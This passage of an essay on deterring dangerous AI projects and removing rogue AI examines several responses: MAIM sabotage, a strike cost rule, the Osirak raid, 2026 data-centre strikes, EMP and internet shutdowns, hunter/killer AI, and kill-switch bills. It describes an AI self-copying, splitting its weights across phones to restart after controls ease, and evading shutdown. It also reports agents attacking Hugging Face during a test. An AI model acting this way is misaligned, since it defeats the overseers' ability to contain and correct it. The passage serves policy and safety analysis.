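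| Covert sabotage | Steals weights, quietly spoils training or makes chips fail more often | It might blame ordinary faults |
| Open cyberattack | Deletes code, or disables a data centre or its power plant | Yes |
| Physical attack | Bombs a data centre or its power plant | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower steps to be enough and physical attacks to be probably unnecessary. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so engineers may not realise that someone has tampered with a disappointing model. This is much like Martin's error in the fleet's software.

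MAIM could restrain a country that isn't breaking any law or treaty. In that case, the country's AI isn't rogue, and a rival country has a motive to attack the project but no legal authority over it.

### When a strike is worth its cost

A simple rule sets out what an attacker has to estimate. It should strike only if:

p × s × H > K

Here p is the probability that the project is dangerous, s is the chance that the strike works, H is the harm a successful strike would prevent, and K is the harm from striking, including retaliation. H and K must use the same unit, such as lives. If s is 0.5, H is 20 and K is 1, the attacker should strike when p is above 0.1.

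| Case | s | H | K | Strike if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 10% |
| The harm is ten times larger | 0.5 | 200 | 1 | 1% |
| The harm is ten times smaller | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 100%, so never |
| Retaliation raises the cost | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 50% |
| The strike is less likely to work | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 50% |

Two governments that agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to attack. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill everybody will accept very weak evidence to justify an attack, while one that expects it to be a powerful but manageable weapon may never find enough.

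In the starting case, an enforcer could also justify many mistaken attacks. If it attacked every project that had just over a 10% chance of being dangerous, about nine in ten of its targets would be harmless. Sabotage is easier to justify because its cost is lower. With a cost of 0.1 and a 30% chance of success, the threshold falls to under 2%.

A strike that only delays a project prevents less harm than one that ends it. If the full harm is 20 and the delay has a one in four chance of preventing it permanently, H falls to 5, and the threshold in the starting case rises from 10% to 40%.

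Another commenter on Yudkowsky's article wrote that risking nuclear war makes sense if the chance of doom is above 99%, but is "absolutely insane" if it is below 20%. Under the rule, the decision depends on more than this probability. Suppose an attack on a nuclear power has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills five billion people, which means 500 million expected deaths. If p is 20%, s is 0.5 and H is all eight billion people alive, the attack saves 800 million lives in expectation and passes the test. If s is 0.25, it fails because it saves 400 million, fewer than the war is expected to kill.

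The chance that an AI from one particular data centre kills everyone is lower than the chance that any AI does. If several other projects could cause the same disaster, destroying one may prevent very little harm.

The rule is hard to trust when H is enormous, because even a tiny, badly estimated p can then justify a war. One reader of Yudkowsky's article warned against drastic action based on a quick calculation of expected value. Another objected that people whose estimates far exceed most experts' should be especially cautious. A government could partly address this by asking several independent groups to estimate p, though they might all rely on the same poor intelligence.

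### The attack on Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 shows that an attacker can know a lot about a site and still be unsure what it will lead to. France had sold Iraq the reactor, so its location, design and approximate starting date were known. Saboteurs had damaged parts of it in France in 1979, and Iranian aircraft had bombed the site in 1980 with little effect. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started operating, which avoided spreading radioactive material. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

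The reactor's purpose was much less certain. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections, and it said the reactor was for research. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route to a bomb but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

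The new programme was harder to find. When the Gulf War began in 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey. The Israeli pilots had destroyed the reactor, but s in the decision rule should be the chance of stopping the dangerous capability, which was much lower than the chance of destroying the reactor.

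Defenders of the raid can reasonably reply that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The raid didn't start a wider war, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's article pointed out, and neither did Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected Syrian reactor. But another commenter replied that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would carry a much greater risk of retaliation.

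### Can rivals see enough to deter each other?

Several critics doubt that MAIM would be as stable as its proponents hope. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would struggle to observe each other's progress. A rival can count the chips in a data centre but may miss a new algorithm that makes them far more useful. The rival may also overestimate a project's progress and attack it.

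Hendrycks and colleagues say that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections. An AI could eventually carry out these inspections, reading secret code on site and reporting only whether the project broke the rules.

Better security would undermine this answer. If a company reached RAND's level 5, its rivals would find it harder to steal the model, but also harder to tell whether they needed to attack.

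It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without people and design their own successors. But companies can hand over research gradually, so the recursion may have no obvious start. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft agreement, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer limits that apply earlier.

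*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that governments should agree in advance on the steps of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should also use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Under the agreed steps, a government would know what its rivals may do, but not which project will provoke them to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. This strengthens deterrence but also makes mistakes more likely. If five rivals each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them made that mistake.

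MAIM also depends on having somebody to threaten, so it can't restrain an AI that has already copied itself. Terrorist groups may not care about retaliation, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep large numbers of AI chips away from them.

### Spreading out, digging in and keeping backups

A government that expects an attack can build its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as an ordinary data centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the government values. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

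Spreading the chips out may be cheaper. The 32,000-chip training run described earlier could use seven sites of about 5,000 chips each. If an attack on each site had an independent 90% chance of success, the attacker would have only a 48% chance of destroying all seven. Destroying five might be enough, though, because the run would take 3.5 times as long on the remaining two. *Superintelligence Strategy* says less about this problem, but it suggests that AI inspectors could help if development becomes less centralised.

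The software may also survive an attack that destroys the data center. During training, engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model to recover from faults. Suppose an attack destroys all 32,000 chips on day 80 of a 90-day run, but the builder has a recent copy elsewhere. The remaining work is 320,000 chip-days, which a reserve site with 4,000 chips could finish in 80 days. If the attack comes after training ends, the builder needs only enough chips to run the model.

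Covert sabotage has an advantage over bombing, which alerts the builder to restore the project from backups. Engineers who haven't noticed that a model is corrupted may save the corruption in every later backup. Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering with weights and training data among the options. However, the attacker would have trouble checking that the sabotage had worked, and a damaged model might behave dangerously in ways neither side expected.

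### Preparing to ride it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that depends much less on stopping anybody. It responds to the danger of an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep the country's options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

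Better defences reduce H, the harm a rival's AI could do. Halving H from 20 to 10 would raise the decision rule's threshold in the starting case from 10% to 20%, so a government would have less reason to attack on uncertain evidence. A more resilient industry would also reduce s for anyone considering an attack on the United States.

This conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller have the better plan if AI gives its first owner a large but temporary advantage. If a superintelligence that nobody controlled could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky expects, withstanding it might be impossible. A country could reasonably prepare its defences while negotiating limits on training, since it doesn't yet know which view is right.

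### Data centres under fire in 2026

Armies attacked several data centres in 2026, all during wars already under way. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war.

| Target | Attacker | Reported motive | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon data centres in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain, early 2026 | Iran | Retaliation for American and Israeli strikes | Both mostly offline more than six months later |
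| Three Yandex data centres in Russia, October 2026 | Ukraine | Retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres | Fire stopped work at one large site, in Sasovo |
| Sberbank's data centre in Balakovo, Russia, 14 October 2026 | Ukraine | Apparently to damage Russia's AI plans | Satellites detected fires |

The Gulf attacks came the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, according to *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). They also made the region less attractive for future AI projects. In September, OpenAI still had not signed a lease at a huge data-centre complex planned for Abu Dhabi, where it was supposed to be the first tenant.

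The Ukrainian attacks come closest to MAIM. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation, but KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that the wider series appeared to target Russia's efforts to develop AI. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026) reports that the drones at Balakovo also targeted nearby energy infrastructure. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) quotes one assessment that the attacks had put Russia far behind, though it is too early to know for how long.

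None of these attackers claimed to be stopping a rogue AI. The attacks show that drones can disable a data centre for months, which supports the claim that such sites are vulnerable. They are much weaker evidence about whether a threat would deter a country at peace. Iran and Ukraine were already fighting, so they risked relatively little more by attacking another building, whereas a country at peace could start a war by doing the same.

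The attacks also harmed people uninvolved in AI development. Yandex provides cloud services that much of Russia relies on, and ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted those services as well as AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centres far from cities. This would protect people living nearby, but customers could still lose services in an attack.

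Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf lost their data permanently. An AI developer who expected an attack would probably keep copies of its model in several countries, so a drone strike could destroy a hospital's only records and leave the dangerous AI intact.

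## Removing an AI that has already spread

An AI with copies in several countries can survive the loss of any one data centre. An enforcer has to remove every copy, including those nobody has found. In two well-known stories, characters avoid having to find each copy by attacking everything the AI could run on.

### The Countermeasure

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers open an ancient archive and wake the Blight, a superintelligence that takes over civilisations. The novel's galaxy has zones with different physical laws. Advanced AI and faster-than-light travel work in the outer zones but not in the Slow Zone, where Earth is. Fugitives from the archive carry away a device called the Countermeasure, which can move the Slow Zone's boundary. When one of the heroes, Pham Nuwen, sets it off, the Slow Zone expands by thousands of light years.

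The Countermeasure changes the conditions that all the Blight's copies depend on, so nobody has to find them. It also moves millions of advanced civilisations into the Slow Zone and strips them of their technology, according to SuperSummary's guide to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and trillions of people die.

Even this doesn't destroy the Blight's war fleet, which is stuck 30 light years from the heroes' planet and will take millennia to drift past. Ravna Bergsndot, who travelled with Pham, can confirm that the planet now lies deep in the Slow Zone, but she never learns whether the change reached far enough to destroy the Blight itself. She chooses to believe that it did. In the sequel, set ten years later, she is still preparing for the fleet, which could destroy the planet's solar system (Letson, 2011, *Russell Letson reviews Vernor Vinge*).

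### The virus released against Samaritan

*Person of Interest* ends with a smaller disaster. Harold Finch releases a virus called Ice-9 to destroy Samaritan, knowing it will also destroy his own AI, the Machine. The A.V. Club's *The moment that truly matters is Person Of Interest’s last episode* describes worldwide panic, looting and economic turmoil, but notes that little of it appears on screen and that the world then carries on as though nothing huge had happened. Somebody contains the virus within about a week.

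A real outbreak in 2017 suggests this is optimistic. NotPetya, a Russian cyberweapon aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. The shipping company Maersk needed ten days to rebuild its network of 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), Andy Greenberg reports that Maersk recovered a vital directory only because a power cut had disconnected one office in Ghana before the virus struck. A rogue AI's backup could likewise survive on a disconnected machine.

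Samaritan has such a backup in a Federal Reserve bank, out of the virus's reach. Finch and his colleague John Reese infect that too, but Samaritan sends a compressed copy of itself to a satellite. A copy of the Machine follows it there and destroys it. The heroes can chase each backup because the Machine tells them where to go. Without the Machine, they would have had little reason to keep looking after the first attack.

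### Nuclear explosions in space

In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer complains that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three of them: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and AI tools that attack other AIs. He chose methods that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He considers them only for an AI that threatens an imminent catastrophe and has spread worldwide, or soon will.

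A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. At its strongest the pulse is about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A windowless, metal-clad building weakens the pulse tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and brick give less protection, but it is still significant.

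Each explosion affects a large area, but the pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The attacker could not set them all off at once, because the atmosphere has to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

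The pulse would also do more damage to the power grid than to a server in a concrete building, because long cables pick up more energy than short wires. A spare drive in a cupboard would probably be safer still. People could lose the electricity and communications they need to fight the AI, and the AI could restart from a backup.

Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could hold at once. He thinks cutting power to the sites the AI is using would probably be better, if the enforcer knows which sites those are.

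### Switching off the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it.

One way to shut down the internet is to attack its routing. The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. Traffic follows these announcements. If the largest networks all withdrew theirs, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. Facebook accidentally withdrew its own in October 2021 and was unreachable for about six hours. An enforcer would need to control nearly all of the largest networks at once, and most of their owners are probably outside the United States. It could also revoke the certificates used to check announcements, much as Braun did in *Rainbows End*, but few networks use them yet.

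Another option is to attack the domain name system. People type a name, and a directory translates it into the numerical address that computers use. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of this directory. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which makes this the easier target. But many computers keep copies of the directory's answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and avoid using names.

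The remaining option is to disconnect internet cables. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. The rest would continue over satellites and private links.

A partial shutdown would slow an AI's copying much more than coordination between its copies. Over a surviving link that carries one megabit per second, a 27-gigabyte model would take 60 hours to transfer, compared with about 50 minutes per copy in Palisade's experiment. A two-kilobyte message with instructions for other copies would take 16 milliseconds.

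All of these methods would leave copies of the AI running on the machines they already occupied. Engineers would have to remove those copies without using the internet to organise the work. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also have to operate without it.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's third option is to release software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would be simple programs that copy themselves and use up computing power on useless calculations. This would leave less for the rogue AI, much as an invasive pest leaves less food for native species. The vermin would have to break into computers and adapt faster than the AI could delete them. Ideally they would have an off switch for use after the crisis, but the AI might find and use it first.

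A hunter/killer AI would instead look for the rogue AI on each machine and remove it. It would have to break into computers, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements conflict, because an AI that has to ask permission may lose to a rogue AI that doesn't, and giving it enough freedom to win may leave people unable to control it.

The Machine's copy in *Person of Interest* shows what the second outcome might look like. After destroying Samaritan on the satellite, it returns to Earth, downloads itself onto empty computers and starts watching people again. Nobody controls it any longer. The series treats this as a happy ending because the Machine is kind.

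The defenders would have a large advantage in computing power. A rogue AI has to use chips in machines it breaks into, while a government could give the hunter whole data centres. If each of the 21,600 copies in the twelve-hour outbreak calculated earlier had one chip, a single site with 100,000 chips would have more than four times as many. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. The extra computing power would help the hunter plan and find software flaws, but it would not help the hunter reach a machine that somebody had unplugged.

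Vermeer suggests sending in AI tools first and then restricting the internet. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, would keep the hunter for later because it can't immediately cut off the chips, networks and power that the rogue AI needs. While copies can double every 50 minutes, the hunter has to remove more than half of them in that time to make the number fall. But if the government has already shut the network down, the hunter can't reach the infected machines. Engineers could perhaps reconnect networks one at a time and let the hunter search each before opening the next.

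Finding the copies may be harder than deleting them. Suppose there are 20,000, and a hunter removes 90% of those it can recognise in each round. If the copies can't multiply, an average of fewer than one will be left after five rounds. If they double between rounds, getting to that point takes six rounds. But if 1% of the copies are dormant and the hunter can't recognise them, those 200 will remain after any number of rounds.

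Programmers have tried simple versions of this idea. In the early 1970s a program called Reaper moved through the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, deleting an experimental program called Creeper. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both had used. Welchia worked more or less as its author intended, but its searches for other computers produced so much traffic that they disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and a US Navy network.

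### What earlier clean-ups left behind

Police and security companies have removed harmful software from very large numbers of computers, but rarely from all of them.

| Software | What the enforcers did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | From 2009, took over the web addresses it used to get instructions | Nearly a million infected machines six years later, from an estimated peak of 9 to 15 million |
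| Emotet | Seized its servers in January 2021 and used them to send out an update, timed to remove it on 25 April | Criminals began rebuilding it that November |
| Qakbot | Took over its servers in August 2023 and sent an uninstaller to infected machines, of which the FBI had identified about 700,000 | New Qakbot emails appeared in December |
| PlugX (one version) | Sent a self-delete command to about 4,200 American computers by January 2025 | Copies on USB drives and disconnected computers could survive |

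The Conficker worm is the most discouraging case because it persisted even after its creators had abandoned it. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. The worm lasted because owners didn't notice it or didn't bother to remove it, whereas a rogue AI might actively resist removal.

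These operations also worked because the malware took orders from central servers. Whoever seized the servers of Emotet or Qakbot could order the software to remove itself, and PlugX had a built-in command for this. A rogue AI may not have this weakness, because independent copies of it would have no central server to seize.

Running copies of an AI should be easier to clear up than Conficker, which could run on any old office PC. A capable model needs a chip with a lot of memory, so investigators would have far fewer machines to search. Stored copies don't need such a chip, so they could be hidden on ordinary devices. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights between many people's devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. When the program reads that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the weights and restarts the AI. Split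 between 1,000 phones, a 27-gigabyte model would take up 27 megabytes on each, about as much as a few photographs.

### Local shutdowns and when to end them

Vermeer leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating one company's network, because they don't reach the whole world. He still thinks they are probably essential to any plan. An operator can switch off a data centre without asking a foreign government, and the damage mostly stays within its own business.

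These measures work best early, while the enforcer can still list the sites. Shutting down copies on 20 servers might take 20 telephone calls, but 20,000 servers could have thousands of owners in dozens of countries, some of whom would refuse or not answer. Cutting the power also leaves the weights on disk, so the AI may restart when the machine does.

Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the AI from doing further harm, from neutralisation, which removes it. If the authorities lift containment before they have neutralised the AI, they face the same threat again, and the AI may have learned from its failed attempt. He suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until engineers have checked them. The surest remedies would be to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected hardware, but he doubts that anyone would do this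 unless the AI had already caused an almost existential disaster.

He sorts containment measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest affect at most one data centre, the next might close cloud regions or national networks, and the most extreme would shut down power and industry, probably harming billions of people. He would use a measure only once the incident had done roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. This protects people from overreaction, but if the copies are doubling every 50 minutes, it could mean waiting until local measures no longer work. A rule based on expected damage would allow earlier action, but someone would have to estimate that damage, which raises the same difficulties as deciding on an air strike.

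Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers", like those that halt stock trading in a crash, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. He prefers deliberate, step-by-step escalation against an AI that is resisting, since it will adapt to each measure. He also argues that stockpiling food and strengthening the power supply would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown.

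### Who could order a shutdown

In July 2026, two members of the U.S. Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Large developers would have to maintain the ability to stop their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Ignoring it could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, a company at the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual AI revenue would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days.

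The bill is much better suited to stopping a model on its developer's servers than one that has spread. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, it would not cover copies outside the developer's control. After an order, the developer would have to preserve the weights, which would help investigators recognise copies elsewhere.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the law didn't apply. But the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Rep. Ted Lieu, who co-wrote it, has cited recent hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass it. Congress had not passed it by 6 August, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

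A British proposal would be more useful against copies on rented servers because it covers data centres as well as AI systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported an amendment that would let ministers shut down either in an emergency. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for this and hold regular drills. They could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, which would protect them from mistaken shutdowns but might take far longer than an outbreak. The government had not endorsed the amendment. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

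Other countries could adapt the emergency plans they already have. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China could build on the national emergency system it has developed since the early 2000s. An article in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, calls for an AI crisis plan that would bring together government, companies and data-centre operators. Neither country would have to create a chain of command during an attack, but existing systems deal mostly with disasters such as floods and epidemics, and a rogue AI might try to evade the response.

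Developers also need plans, and California's law requires large ones to publish how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But a developer can't lawfully break into somebody else's server, even to delete its own stolen model, though police sometimes can. The FBI used court warrants to remove the PlugX malware from American computers without first asking their owners, and French police led the work abroad. The warrants took months to obtain and carry out, and applied only to machines in the United States.
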